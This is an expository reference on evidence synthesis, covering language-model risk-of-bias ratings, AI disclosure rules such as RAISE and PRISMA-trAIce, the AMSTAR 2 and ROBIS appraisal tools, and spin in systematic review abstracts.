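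One trial from the study, Dobkin (2020), received three different overall verdicts. The review authors had some concerns about how the researchers measured the outcome. The panel thought missing data put the result at high risk, and ChatGPT-o3 rated every domain as low risk. A reader who saw only one of these verdicts wouldn't know that the other assessors disagreed.

The domain of deviations from the intended interventions is especially difficult to judge. Agreement (kappa) was 0.03 between ChatGPT-o3 and the panel, and only 0.25 between the panel and the review authors. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether ten models' judgements followed from their own answers to the signalling questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was consistent 95% of the time on randomisation but only 58% of the time on deviations.

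Ordinary software can fix this kind of inconsistency by applying the flowchart. When Huang, Lai and colleagues did this with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreement with human reviewers on deviations rose from 55% to 95% in 20 trials assessed for the effect of sticking to the treatment. But the reviewers had rated 19 of those trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system that divides the work similarly. A model answers the questions, a person checks the answers, and software applies the flowchart.

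The flowchart helps only if the answers are right. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, examined 74 disagreements between a model and Cochrane authors. In 55 of them, the model had found the same information but judged it differently. In Huang and Lai's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a clear mistake of this kind when it quoted a statement that the researchers had used Excel's random-number function, but answered "no information" to the question of whether the sequence was random.

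Non-randomised studies seem to be harder still. In a 2026 paper in a BMJ journal, Wang, Murad and Rajjo had Claude, Gemini and GPT rate 171 of them twice with ROBINS-I. They compared model and human ratings only where two human teams had agreed and the model had given the same rating both times. Even then, Gemini matched just 40% of the overall human ratings and GPT 23%. Depending on the domain, Claude's two runs agreed 80% to 98% of the time, but it matched the human ratings only 14% to 69% of the time.

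Models do better with narrower questions. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (2026), o3-mini averaged 92% accuracy on 22 predefined criteria across 33 articles. This cost less than $6, compared with about $650 for people to do the work in duplicate. Stronger models than these are now available, so error rates may be lower.

### Rating a mixture of web pages

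Some AI systems for literature reviews, including PARIS, skip this appraisal. An assistant that tried it would often be unable to use RoB 2 or ROBINS-I, because news stories and company pages aren't studies. It could still judge how well each source supports the claim it is cited for, much as RoB 2 judges one result at a time. Suppose an answer about standing desks cites three sources:

| Source | Claim | A useful judgement |
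|---|---|---|
| Journal article on trial A | The desks reduced pain by 0.8 points | High risk of bias: 12 of 50 standing-desk users gave no final score |
| News story about trial B | The desks reduced pain by 0.6 points | Second-hand: the assistant did not read the trial itself |
| Manufacturer's website | Eight in ten customers have less pain | No comparison group, and the company sells the desk |
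| Manufacturer's website | The desk costs $400 | Reliable for this claim |

The manufacturer's website appears twice, with separate ratings, because it is a poor source on back pain but a good one on price. The company's financial interest matters more on the website than it would in a trial, because the website describes no methods for readers to check.

There are good reasons to doubt such ratings. A model can produce a plausible label without having found the evidence for it. In Liang's study, about 36% of GPT-5's answers lacked support in the trial reports, even though its overall verdicts were nearly always right. This figure is probably too high, because the checker, also GPT-5, was given only five short passages for each answer and found more support when given more text. Readers also learn little from ratings if every source gets the same one, and most of the models in Nyrhi's study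 rated the majority of trials as having at least some concerns.

Human ratings are unreliable too, but they are still useful when the assessor gives a reason that others can check. Readers have to trust the assistant if it only says "high risk of bias", but they can look up the detail if it says "12 of 50 standing-desk users gave no final score". Models may also be more consistent on factual matters. In Adam's study, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs 90% of the time for conflicts of interest, compared with 62% across all domains. None of these studies tested ratings of news stories or company pages, so models could do better or worse on those.

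A rating should also affect the answer. Sterne and colleagues encourage reviewers to pool results separately by risk of bias. Leaving out trial A would change the average for the four longer trials from −0.5 to −0.4, so the assistant could tell the reader that the conclusion doesn't depend on the weakest trial. But it shouldn't label the manufacturer's website "low quality" and then repeat the eight-in-ten claim as a fact.

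## What must review authors now disclose about their use of AI?

When a review team uses a model to screen abstracts or judge risk of bias, readers need to know which decisions the model made and whether anyone checked them. Under PRISMA 2020, authors should report automation tools, but the guideline appeared before language models could do much of this work. Organisations that publish reviews have since written more detailed rules.

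### The joint position statement

The main rules come from Cochrane and three similar organisations: the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In November 2025, their journals jointly published *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It allows authors who publish with the four organisations to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

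Authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". These judgements include deciding which studies are eligible, extracting data, rating bias, combining results, and drafting text about the strength of the evidence. A team must therefore disclose its use of a model to suggest ratings, even if a person makes the final decision. Authors generally don't have to declare AI help with spelling, grammar or structure.

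Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They should describe in their protocol how they plan to use AI and report five things in the finished review. The examples here are invented.

| What authors report | Example from the standing-desk review |
|---|---|
| Name, version and date | GPT-5.4, used on 4 May 2026 |
| Purpose and stage | Screened 2,000 titles and abstracts |
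| Justification | In a pilot on 600 records, it kept all 12 that two people had judged relevant |
| Interests in the tool, and who funds it | No author has financial ties to OpenAI, which funds and sells the model |
| Limitations and their likely effect | The pilot used only English abstracts, so the model may miss more trials in other languages |

Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts, the model's outputs and any code, and describe how they verified the outputs.

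The justification is the hardest part. Authors can cite a published evaluation or a similar review that used the same tool, but they may also need to run a pilot of their own. A small pilot doesn't prove much. If a tool misses a share *q* of relevant records, the chance that a pilot with *n* relevant records reveals no misses is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Single human screeners missed about 13% of relevant studies in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. A tool with the same miss rate would have a 19% chance of missing nothing in the pilot shown in the table. The pilot would need 22 relevant records to bring that chance below 5%. Since only about 2% of the records are relevant, two people would have to screen roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 by hand. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that pilots take time and skill, and leave review authors to decide whether the gain is worth it.

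They do suggest that AI could act as a second screener in rapid reviews, which often rely on only one, and this use needs less trust in the model. The gaze review by Figalová and colleagues supports this, since GPT-5.4 caught most of the eligible records that the lead reviewer had missed.

The statement also requires human oversight but does not specify how many decisions a person must check. A team that rechecked every exclusion and a team that rechecked 50 could both report human oversight. Readers can tell the difference only if each team reports what it checked.

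### RAISE and the developers of AI tools

The statement is based on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers. RAISE 1 makes recommendations for authors, methods researchers, review organisations and developers. RAISE 2 covers building and testing AI tools, and RAISE 3 covers choosing and using them.

More than 30 people from different organisations wrote the papers, according to Thomas and Hair's April 2026 presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The group posted a single paper online in September 2024, replaced it with three in 2025, and has updated them since. By the time of the presentation, it had submitted them to the journal *Research Synthesis Methods*.

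The four organisations' support for RAISE is not an independent endorsement, because nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE. One of the nine, James Thomas, designed the review software EPPI-Reviewer, according to his National Academies biography.

RAISE asks developers to explain publicly how their tools work, publish full evaluations, and disclose limitations, biases and conflicts of interest. It also asks them to keep the records they use to develop prompts separate from those they use for testing. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, illustrate the reason for this separation with the example of two medical students. One scored 95% after seeing a leaked copy of the exam, and the other scored 68% without cheating, so the higher score is a less reliable measure of what the student knows.

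Developers don't have to comply, but review teams can refuse to use their tools. RAISE 3 gives teams a "responsible handover framework", with questions about a tool's purpose, training and testing data, performance, ease of use, and terms and documentation. The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with extra precautions, or not proceed. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to consider rejecting a tool if nobody can audit its outputs, if only the developer's own tests support its performance claims, or if the developer doesn't answer questions.

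Cochrane used the RAISE framework to help score the tools that developers submitted for its planned experiment on AI in review updates. It chose two of the 48 submissions, according to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* (2026), a guide by Nested Knowledge, which makes one of the chosen tools. Developers who want to sell to reviewers therefore have some reason to follow RAISE.

A team that uses the framework still has to decide how many errors it can accept. Thomas and Hair say that reviewers have not agreed on how well a tool must perform.

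RAISE 3 also grades uses of AI, and the grade affects what authors must disclose. Cochrane explains that authors need only briefly justify an "acceptable" use, but must describe how people checked the output when a use requires human verification. Nested Knowledge, in an unofficial reading, counts five grades and puts using language models to synthesise results across studies in the lowest, "not acceptable for use".

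Thomas and Hair make a related point in their slides: "Summarisation is not synthesis". A model that reports four standing-desk trials with less pain and three with more has summarised the evidence. Synthesis would also mean deciding whether one-week and 26-week trials belong in the same average, and testing whether the conclusion depends on that decision.

### The 17 items of PRISMA-trAIce

The joint statement leaves many details to authors. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed a longer checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. The team, from an institute of aircraft production technology in Hamburg, took items from existing guidelines for reporting medical research on AI and fitted them to the structure of PRISMA 2020. The article gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17:

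| Item | What authors report |
|---|---|
| T1 Title | AI assistance, if it played a substantial role (optional) |
| A1 Abstract | The tools, the stages and their main role |
| I1 Introduction | Why the team chose to use AI |
| M1 Protocol | Whether the protocol specified the AI methods, and any departures from it |
| M2 Identification | Name, version, developer and how to get access |
| M3 Purpose | The stage and exact task for each tool |
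| M4 Input | Data used to train or adjust the tool, and the data it processed |
| M5 Output | The format, and any automatic processing before people saw it |
| M6 Prompts | Full prompts or a detailed description, model settings, and how the team refined the prompts |
| M7 Other settings | Algorithms, thresholds and configurations |
| M8 Human oversight | Who checked the outputs, what share they checked, whether they worked independently, and how they settled disagreements |
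| M9 Evaluation methods | How the team tested the tool, and against what standard |
| M10 Data governance | Storage, privacy, security and copyright |
| R1 Study selection | Separate counts of records that AI and people excluded |
| R2 Evaluation results | The tool's measured performance |
| D1 Limitations | Problems with the AI, and how they may have affected the findings |
| D2 Implications | Benefits and difficulties for future reviews |

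Item M8 would distinguish the team that rechecked every exclusion from the team that rechecked 50. M7 can matter a great deal. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 missed far more eligible records when it received them all in one file than when it received them in batches. A reader who knew only the model and the prompt would not know which result to expect.

### Why the PRISMA Executive refused to endorse it

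The PRISMA-trAIce checklist is not an official extension of PRISMA, although its name suggests it is. Five members of the PRISMA Executive, which oversees the standard and its extensions, rejected the checklist in a letter published in August 2026 (Moher, Page and colleagues, *PRISMA-trAIce*).

The Executive expects developers to apply before they create an extension and then to agree on the items through a formal consensus process. Holst and colleagues did not follow this procedure. The letter also says they gave very little information about how they selected the items. It argues that authors take the PRISMA name as a sign that a guideline was developed rigorously, and that using the name could leave them unsure how to combine the guideline with PRISMA 2020.

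Holst and colleagues had already acknowledged that they had not held a consensus meeting or tested the checklist with users. They argued that a guideline that took several years to develop could be out of date when it was published, and that undisclosed use of AI was the more urgent risk. They proposed publishing the checklist immediately and revising it every year with comments from other researchers.

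Another extension, PRISMA-AI, supports their point about delay. It covers reviews of AI interventions, such as software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. Its developers registered the project in May 2022 and planned to publish that year, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews*. In 2026, PRISMA still listed it as under development. But their own checklist could have used more review, because the text and table disagree about the number of items.

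The letter does not criticise any individual item and agrees that PRISMA needs guidance on using AI as a tool. Members of the Executive are leading work on official guidance, which they said would appear "soon" on the PRISMA website. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. For now, authors can use PRISMA-trAIce as a list of useful details to report, but shouldn't present it as an official PRISMA standard.

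### What authors report in practice

Reviews that disclose AI use often omit these details. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (2026), examined 188 reviews with a dedicated statement on AI or automation. Three-quarters reported using language models, and in 92% the authors used AI or other automation tools for writing the manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues judged that the reviews reported too little about prompts and human checks. Only 42% cited a protocol registered in advance.

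The study came out in February 2026, so most of these authors had probably finished their reviews before the joint statement appeared. Its sample included only reviews with an AI statement, so it can't show how many other teams used AI without saying so.

Authors who do justify their choice of tool will often cite a published evaluation. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), examined 229 such evaluations published or posted up to December 2025. The evaluations covered 440 tests of language models on review tasks, including screening and data extraction. Lai and colleagues scored how completely the evaluations reported each item, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.52 overall, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the protocol.

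These evaluations claimed that a model outperformed a comparator in 65% of tests and described a model as ready for practical use in 48%, nearly always with qualifications.

Lai and colleagues also looked for safeguards against inflated results. One is locking the test set, which means setting aside the test records before developing the prompt. They found this reported for only one of the 440 tests. Researchers may have locked other test sets without reporting it, but readers can't tell.

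Suppose researchers try ten prompts on a test set with 20 relevant records, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. The chance that a particular prompt keeps all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the prompts made independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of the ten kept all 20 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

The researchers could then publish the best prompt and report a sensitivity of 100%. Real prompts lead to many of the same mistakes, so the chance of this would be lower, but choosing the best score would still exaggerate the tool's performance. The size of the problem is unclear. Lai and colleagues rated 61% of their assessments of methodological quality as low risk despite the missing safeguards.

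This weakens the justification that the joint statement requires. A team can satisfy the rule by citing and accurately describing a published evaluation that overstates how well the tool works. A pilot on the team's own records is better evidence if the team finalizes the prompt before testing it.

### Assistants that answer users directly

A Cochrane author who uses a model to screen trials of standing desks must name the model, justify using it and describe its limitations, and an editor can ask for anything the author leaves out. But when someone asks an AI assistant whether standing desks help, the same model may search for, select and summarise the trials by itself. The joint statement doesn't apply to that answer, because nobody is submitting a review to one of the four organisations. RAISE calls for developers to be open about tools for evidence synthesis, but it can't require any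 disclosure about a particular answer from an assistant.

Another guideline, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), covers how researchers should report studies that test health advice from chatbots. It has 12 items, and its developers consulted 531 people, according to UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)*. CHART places no duty on the companies whose chatbots give the advice.

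A developer could attach the model's name, version and date to every answer and link to published tests of its performance. Human oversight would be harder to provide, because the person who asked the question often acts on the answer before anyone else sees it.

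## Do AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS give reliable verdicts on a review?

A team may disclose everything, including its use of AI, and still do the review badly, so readers also need an appraisal tool. The tool is useful if different people who apply it reach the same verdict, and if that verdict separates sound reviews from unsound ones.

### From 16 answers to one rating

The questions in AMSTAR 2 cover a review from its plan to its conclusions. Shea and colleagues call seven of them critical because failing any one can undermine the whole review.

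| Stage | Critical items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | 2: methods set in advance, with departures justified | 1: PICO elements stated; 3: choice of study designs explained |
| Finding studies | 4: comprehensive search; 7: excluded studies listed and justified | 5: two people selected studies; 6: two people extracted data |
| Describing and judging studies | 9: satisfactory assessment of risk of bias | 8: included studies described in detail; 10: funding of those studies reported |
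| Combining results | 11: appropriate meta-analysis; 15: publication bias investigated | 12: effect of biased studies on the pooled result tested; 14: differences between results explained |
| Conclusions and interests | 13: risk of bias considered in the interpretation | 16: the reviewers' own funding and conflicts reported |

(Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, so the published ones look too favourable.)

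Assessors answer "yes" or "no", with "partial yes" available on some items. They then rate their confidence in the review by its worst failures:

| Confidence | Critical flaws | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one |
| Moderate | None | Two or more |
| Low | One | Any number |
| Critically low | Two or more | Any number |

Shea and colleagues describe this scheme as advisory. They ask assessors to decide in advance which items are critical for their topic, and they warn against adding the answers into a score, because a total could hide a serious flaw behind several minor strengths.

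### How ROBIS differs

ROBIS has three phases. In the first, which is optional, assessors judge whether the review addresses the question the reader wants answered. In the second, they look for problems in four domains: the eligibility criteria, the identification and selection of studies, data collection and appraisal, and the synthesis. They answer 21 signalling questions across these domains and rate their concern about each domain as low, high or unclear.

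The third phase asks three more questions about how the authors interpreted their findings, and ends with an overall verdict on the risk of bias. A problem in the second phase doesn't determine that verdict. If the standing-desk team searched too few databases but allowed for this in its conclusions, Whiting and colleagues would still let an assessor judge the review to be at low risk.

This leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Some teams have written their own rules to reduce it, but the rules differ, so the same answers can produce different verdicts. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* rates the risk "unclear" after one unfavourable answer and "high" after two or more. *Tripterygium wilfordii Hook. f. Preparations for Rheumatoid Arthritis* rates it "high" after a single "no" or "probably no" in the third phase.

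### Both tools on the same 200 reviews

Researchers developing an AI appraisal tool published a direct comparison in 2025. They recruited 27 volunteers through a Cochrane website, trained them, and had them rate 200 systematic reviews with both tools. Under ROBIS, 81% of the reviews were at high risk of bias, and under AMSTAR 2, 73% warranted low or critically low confidence. The researchers deliberately included many Cochrane reviews, so a random sample would probably have done worse.

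The tools gave opposing verdicts on 18 reviews (9%). The published totals imply that in 17 of these, AMSTAR 2 gave a high or moderate rating and ROBIS found a high risk of bias. The verdicts conflict because the tools cover different things. For example, only AMSTAR 2 covers who funded the included studies, and only ROBIS covers whether eligibility restrictions were appropriate.

The 9% disagreement rate makes the tools look more interchangeable than they are, because most reviews failed both. Among the 55 reviews that received a favourable verdict from at least one tool, the verdicts differed for 18, or about a third. Those 55 would matter most to someone looking for a review to rely on.

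### Whether two people reach the same answer

The volunteers agreed with the senior assessors who checked their work more than 70% of the time on three-quarters of the items, and at least 59% of the time on every item. Agreement was lowest on whether the search was comprehensive. Each volunteer had first completed at least three practice assessments and received detailed feedback and written rules for interpreting vague questions. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what other users can expect, partly because simple percentages include agreement by chance.

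Studies that correct for chance agreement between raters give mixed results. Shea and colleagues had three pairs of raters apply AMSTAR 2 to 54 reviews, and 46 of the 50 kappa values showed moderate or better agreement. But when Pieper and colleagues had four people apply both tools to 30 reviews, kappa was only 0.30 for AMSTAR 2 and 0.28 for ROBIS.

Agreement also depends on how well the review is written up. In the pilot of ROBIS, two people independently rated eight reviews on five points each. They agreed on 26 of the 40 ratings, including 18 of 20 for Cochrane reviews, which leaves 8 of 20 for the others. Whiting and colleagues suggest that Cochrane reviews may be easier to rate because they have fewer problems or because they describe their methods in more detail. The raters' notes supported the second explanation, since some disagreements came from how each person handled missing information.

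In the 200-review study, assessors took a median of 51 minutes to apply AMSTAR 2 and 64 minutes to apply ROBIS when they used that tool first, not counting time spent reading the review.

### The objection that nearly everything fails

Li and colleagues rated 79 of the 81 heart failure reviews they assessed as critically low and the other two as low. The reviews came from leading journals. Other researchers had already described a "floor effect", in which so many reviews get the bottom rating that the rating no longer distinguishes between them. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, shows the same pattern. The first 14 reviews in its table include between 6 and 315 studies each, and all are rated "critically low".

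Two items account for most of the result in heart failure. Only 5% of the reviews passed item 2, on protocols, and only 5% passed item 7, on excluded studies. At least 90% must therefore have failed both, which is enough for "critically low" however well the team did everything else. On the other five critical items, between 60% and 88% passed. If the answers to those five were independent, the share of reviews with no flaw in any of them would be:

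0.86 × 0.69 × 0.78 × 0.88 × 0.60 ≈ 24%

Treating protocols and exclusion lists as ordinary items would therefore have spread the ratings out considerably.

Some of the failures may reflect incomplete reporting rather than how the teams worked. All nine Cochrane reviews in the sample failed the protocol item because they didn't report a protocol, although Cochrane requires one for every review. In the 200-review study, where assessors also consulted public protocols, every Cochrane review with a meta-analysis passed the same item.

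Small reviews have trouble satisfying item 15, which covers publication bias. The usual check is a funnel plot, which compares the results of large and small studies and needs at least ten studies in total. Most of the heart failure reviews that failed this item had fewer than ten studies and reported no test. A meta-analysis of four standing-desk trials would have the same problem, and a strict assessor could rate it no higher than "low".

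Shea and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2017. They described their list of critical items as a suggestion. They also said that a search or a list of excluded studies might not be critical when the literature is well known, and that further information from the review authors could resolve an apparent flaw. Li and colleagues neither changed the list nor contacted the review authors. But readers can't easily compare ratings if every team chooses its own critical items.

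The 200-review study weakens the claim that AMSTAR 2 cannot separate reviews at all. AMSTAR 2 gave high or moderate ratings to 52 of 68 Cochrane reviews but to only two of the 132 others. ROBIS rated only one of those 132 at low risk of bias. Both tools distinguish reviews produced under strict editorial rules from the rest, but they offer little help to someone choosing between two ordinary journal reviews. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively validate AMSTAR 2, so a poor rating is a reason for caution and doesn't show that the review's conclusion is wrong.

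### AI models as assessors

A model needs a few minutes at most for an appraisal that takes a person an hour. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, April 2024) tested five models on 112 reviews, using PRISMA and the original 11-item AMSTAR. On AMSTAR, the models matched the human consensus on 53% to 74% of items, while individual people matched it on 89%. The comparison favoured the people because each had helped form the consensus. All five models are also long out of date.

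Woelfle and colleagues also paired a person with a model, accepted the answers on which the two agreed, and left the rest for a second person. The accepted AMSTAR answers matched the consensus 91% to 95% of the time, and the second person had to rate about 30% of items.

*Can AI assess literature like experts?* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human reviewers on four tools, using an index on which lower values mean closer agreement. The average was 0.422, which the paper calls high agreement. But PEDro and CASP, two checklists with clearly defined answers, scored 0.167 and 0.252. If the average weights the four tools equally, the other two, AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2, must have averaged about 0.63. The models seem to have agreed less with human reviewers on questions that required more judgement.

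In the most detailed test, *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) used ten models to check whether reviews reported each PRISMA item. Average accuracy was about 79% when the models received the checklist and 45% when they had only the manuscript. The researchers then ran one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 rehabilitation reviews, where it had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%.

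In this study, a "positive" is an item that human raters marked as reported. The model correctly identified 95.1% of these items but only 49.3% of the omissions.

How far to trust an answer also depends on how many items are reported in the first place. Overall accuracy was 78.2%, so the share of reported items, *x*, must satisfy:

0.951*x* + 0.493(1 − *x*) = 0.782

This gives *x* ≈ 0.63. For every 100 items, the results would then be roughly:

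| Model's answer | Reported | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reported" | 60 | 19 | 79 |
| "Missing" | 3 | 18 | 21 |

The model's "reported" answers are right 60 times out of 79 (76%), which is only a little better than the 63% from assuming that every item was reported. Its "missing" answers are more informative and are right 18 times out of 21 (86%).

The model's "reported" verdicts were less reliable when few reviews met an item. Only 19 of the 120 reviews met PRISMA item 16b, on naming excluded studies. The model credited 17 of them, but also 23 of the 101 that hadn't met it, so only 17 of its 40 "reported" verdicts (43%) were right. On 14 other items, it missed every omission that the human raters had found.

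Kataoka and colleagues suggest that models with high sensitivity may suit a first check, to avoid missing items. But they count a reported item as a positive, so a model with high sensitivity is lenient, and an editor looking for omissions needs high specificity. In a smaller test on ten emergency medicine reviews, GPT-5 caught 86% of omissions but wrongly flagged 23% of the reported items.

Other models have also been lenient about reporting. In a 2025 study by Forero and colleagues, cited by Kataoka and colleagues, models overestimated adherence to PRISMA by 23% to 30% compared with experts. A plausible reason is that models give credit when a methods section mentions a topic without the required detail. By contrast, models are often strict when they rate the risk of bias in trials.

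Researchers already rely on models for this work. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract the data from each review and rate it on AMSTAR 2 in a single step. Small error rates matter here because the overall rating depends on several answers. An assessor who gets each of the seven critical items right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all seven right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Those mistakes could easily change the rating of a good review, though many would not change the rating of one that already has three or four critical flaws.

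### Rating an AI-made review

The first PARIS run, in which AI agents produced a review on chatbots and student learning, shows how AMSTAR 2 can be applied to such a review. Cruz and colleagues did not rate the review with AMSTAR 2, so the ratings below are this reference's own interpretation of their description, based on the checklist published by AMSTAR.

| Critical item | What happened in the run | Rating |
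|---|---|---|
| 2: Protocol | A template set the goal, dates and databases, but there was no registration or plan for assessing bias, and the conductor wrote a rule for borderline papers during screening | No |
| 4: Search | Three sources returned records, and the agents logged every query, but the first round took only the first page of results | Partial yes at most |
| 7: Exclusions | The saved files give reasons for exclusions, but the team has not yet released them | No, until the team publishes them |
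| 9: Risk of bias | PARIS has no step for assessing it | No |
| 11: Meta-analysis | The run did not pool any results | Does not apply |
| 13: Bias in the interpretation | The draft points out short experiments and self-reported outcomes, but had no assessment of bias to draw on | No, though an assessor could disagree |
| 15: Publication bias | The run did not pool any results | Does not apply |

The overall rating is critically low. Full credit on items 4, 7 and 13 would not change it, because the run would still have two clear flaws. Registering a protocol and adding an assessment of bias would fix both.

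The rating is harsh in one respect, because Shea and colleagues did not design AMSTAR 2 for scoping reviews, which map a field instead of estimating an effect, and Cruz and colleagues describe the system's output as closer to a scoping review. The run could still be a useful guide to what researchers have studied, but it would not be good support for a claim that chatbots improve learning, since nobody assessed the bias in the studies. A reader who saw only the "critically low" rating also could not distinguish the run from 79 of the 81 heart failure reviews.

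An AI assessor might have been more lenient. After the second PARIS run, the system's own reviewer agent checked the draft against PRISMA and accepted a "QualityScore" in place of a risk-of-bias assessment. That score measures features such as citation patterns and the similarity of abstracts, but not whether a trial lost a quarter of its participants.

### Which questions suit an AI answer

Several items need almost no change to apply to an AI assistant. A rater can ask whether the assistant set its criteria before searching, listed the relevant sources it rejected, explained why its sources disagree, and accounted for their weaknesses in its conclusion. The question about who funded each study applies equally well to a manufacturer's website. The first phase of ROBIS is also useful, because an assistant may answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

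Other items are too easy for software to pass. Item 4 covers how many databases a team searched and whether it provided its search terms, but not how many of the results it looked at, so the PARIS run can earn a "partial yes" despite its shallow first round.

Item 5 has a similar gap. A team can pass if two reviewers agree on at least 80% of a sample of studies and one of them then selects the rest. Two runs of one model can pass this test and still miss the same studies, as GPT-5.4 did in the gaze review. For AI, the item would have to require a second screener that makes different mistakes, such as a person.

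The items on meta-analysis apply only when an assistant combines results itself, for example by averaging the standing-desk trials. Publication bias is a concern even when the assistant doesn't average results, but few answers cite enough studies for a funnel plot. A rater could instead check whether the assistant searched trial registries for studies with unpublished results.

The overall rating is the part least suited to AI answers. Most ordinary AI answers have no protocol and no list of excluded sources, so nearly all would be rated "critically low". If developers used that rating as a training signal, a model that began listing its excluded sources would get the same score as before. Separate ratings for each item would reward that improvement and show readers which part of the answer to check.

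## Can a fully reported review still mislead?

Suppose two teams each review the four standing-desk trials that lasted at least four weeks. Both report every item on the PRISMA checklist and calculate an average difference in pain of −0.5 points. The first team concludes that standing desks reduce back pain and that employers should provide them. The second concludes that the desks may reduce pain, but that the evidence is weak because only 400 workers took part and they all rated their own pain.

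The first team mentions the same weaknesses in its discussion section, so its report is complete. But many people read only the abstract and would get different advice from each team.

### Three kinds of spin

Researchers call presentation that makes findings look more favourable than the results warrant "spin". It can be unintentional, since authors who believe in a treatment may not notice they have oversold it. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, identified 39 types from the literature on misleading reviews and their own discussions, and sorted them into three categories. Of the 39 types, 28 can occur in the main text and 21 in the title or abstract. The standing-desk examples in this table are invented.

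| Category | Published example | Standing-desk equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | An abstract didn't mention that only 8 of the review's 36 trials contributed to the main meta-analysis | The abstract mentions seven trials, but the average comes from four |
| Misleading interpretation | The authors called albumin "a safe treatment" although their results could not rule out more deaths | The authors say the desks don't cause leg discomfort, based on one small trial |
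| Inappropriate extrapolation | A review of a class of psoriasis drugs drew a conclusion about one of them | A review of several kinds of desk recommends one brand |

The albumin review shows that a fully reported review can still contain spin. Albumin is a blood protein that doctors give to some seriously ill patients as part of fluid treatment. The pooled relative risk of death was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.28, so the data were compatible with anywhere from 5% fewer deaths to 28% more. For patients with burns, the relative risk was 1.76 (0.91 to 2.78). Neither result was statistically significant, and the review treated this as evidence of safety, though readers could see from the reported intervals that the data hadn't ruled out a substantial increase in deaths.

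Yavchitz and colleagues also asked Cochrane members to rank the 21 types that occur in abstracts by how likely they were to distort a reader's interpretation. The 122 people in the final analysis ranked unsupported recommendations for clinical practice first, followed by titles that suggest an unsupported benefit and selective reporting of favourable outcomes. The ranking reflects the opinions of about a quarter of the people invited and doesn't measure what readers believed.

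A reporting standard can prevent some of this. Authors who follow PRISMA, for example, must say how many studies contributed to each synthesis. But Yavchitz and colleagues point out that the version of PRISMA then in use gave authors little guidance on interpreting their results.

### How common spin is in abstracts

Estimates of how common spin is vary widely between medical topics. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* found at least one of the nine most severe types in 7.9% of 114 abstracts, while *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found spin in 38% of 200. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* found it in 52% of 54 reviews of arm and hand surgery. *Three in every four systematic reviews and meta‐analyses* found it in 18 of 24 reviews of a type of knee ligament surgery.

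The highest figure comes from *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma*, which assessed 79 reviews of this injection for knee arthritis and found at least one type of spin in all of them. However, the assessors also counted less severe types, which makes it easier for a review to be classed as having spin.

Some of the variation probably comes from differences between assessors. In the knee ligament study, 15 of 24 abstracts selectively reported or overemphasised favourable outcomes, compared with only 2 of 54 in the study of arm and hand surgery. The most common fault in the arm and hand study, found in 27 abstracts, was claiming a benefit despite signs of reporting bias. Surgeons in neighbouring specialties may misreport results in different ways, but it seems at least as likely that the two teams of assessors applied different standards. Yavchitz and colleagues acknowledge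 that identifying spin is subjective.

These studies show that spin is common in several fields, but they can't provide a single rate for systematic reviews as a whole.

### What spin does to readers

The best evidence on how spin affects readers comes from randomised trials, although most of these used reports of single studies instead of reviews. In one trial, 300 clinicians each read an abstract about a cancer treatment that had shown no significant effect on the study's main outcome. Half read the original, whose conclusion contained spin, and half read a version without it. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

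A later trial with 622 primary care doctors in Japan found almost no difference in perceived benefit (0.07 points, interval −0.28 to 0.42). The researchers made sure every abstract clearly reported the main outcome. The doctors also considered the exaggerated conclusions less valid. This suggests that spin does less harm when the abstract also reports the main result clearly, although the two trials also differed in their readers and abstracts.

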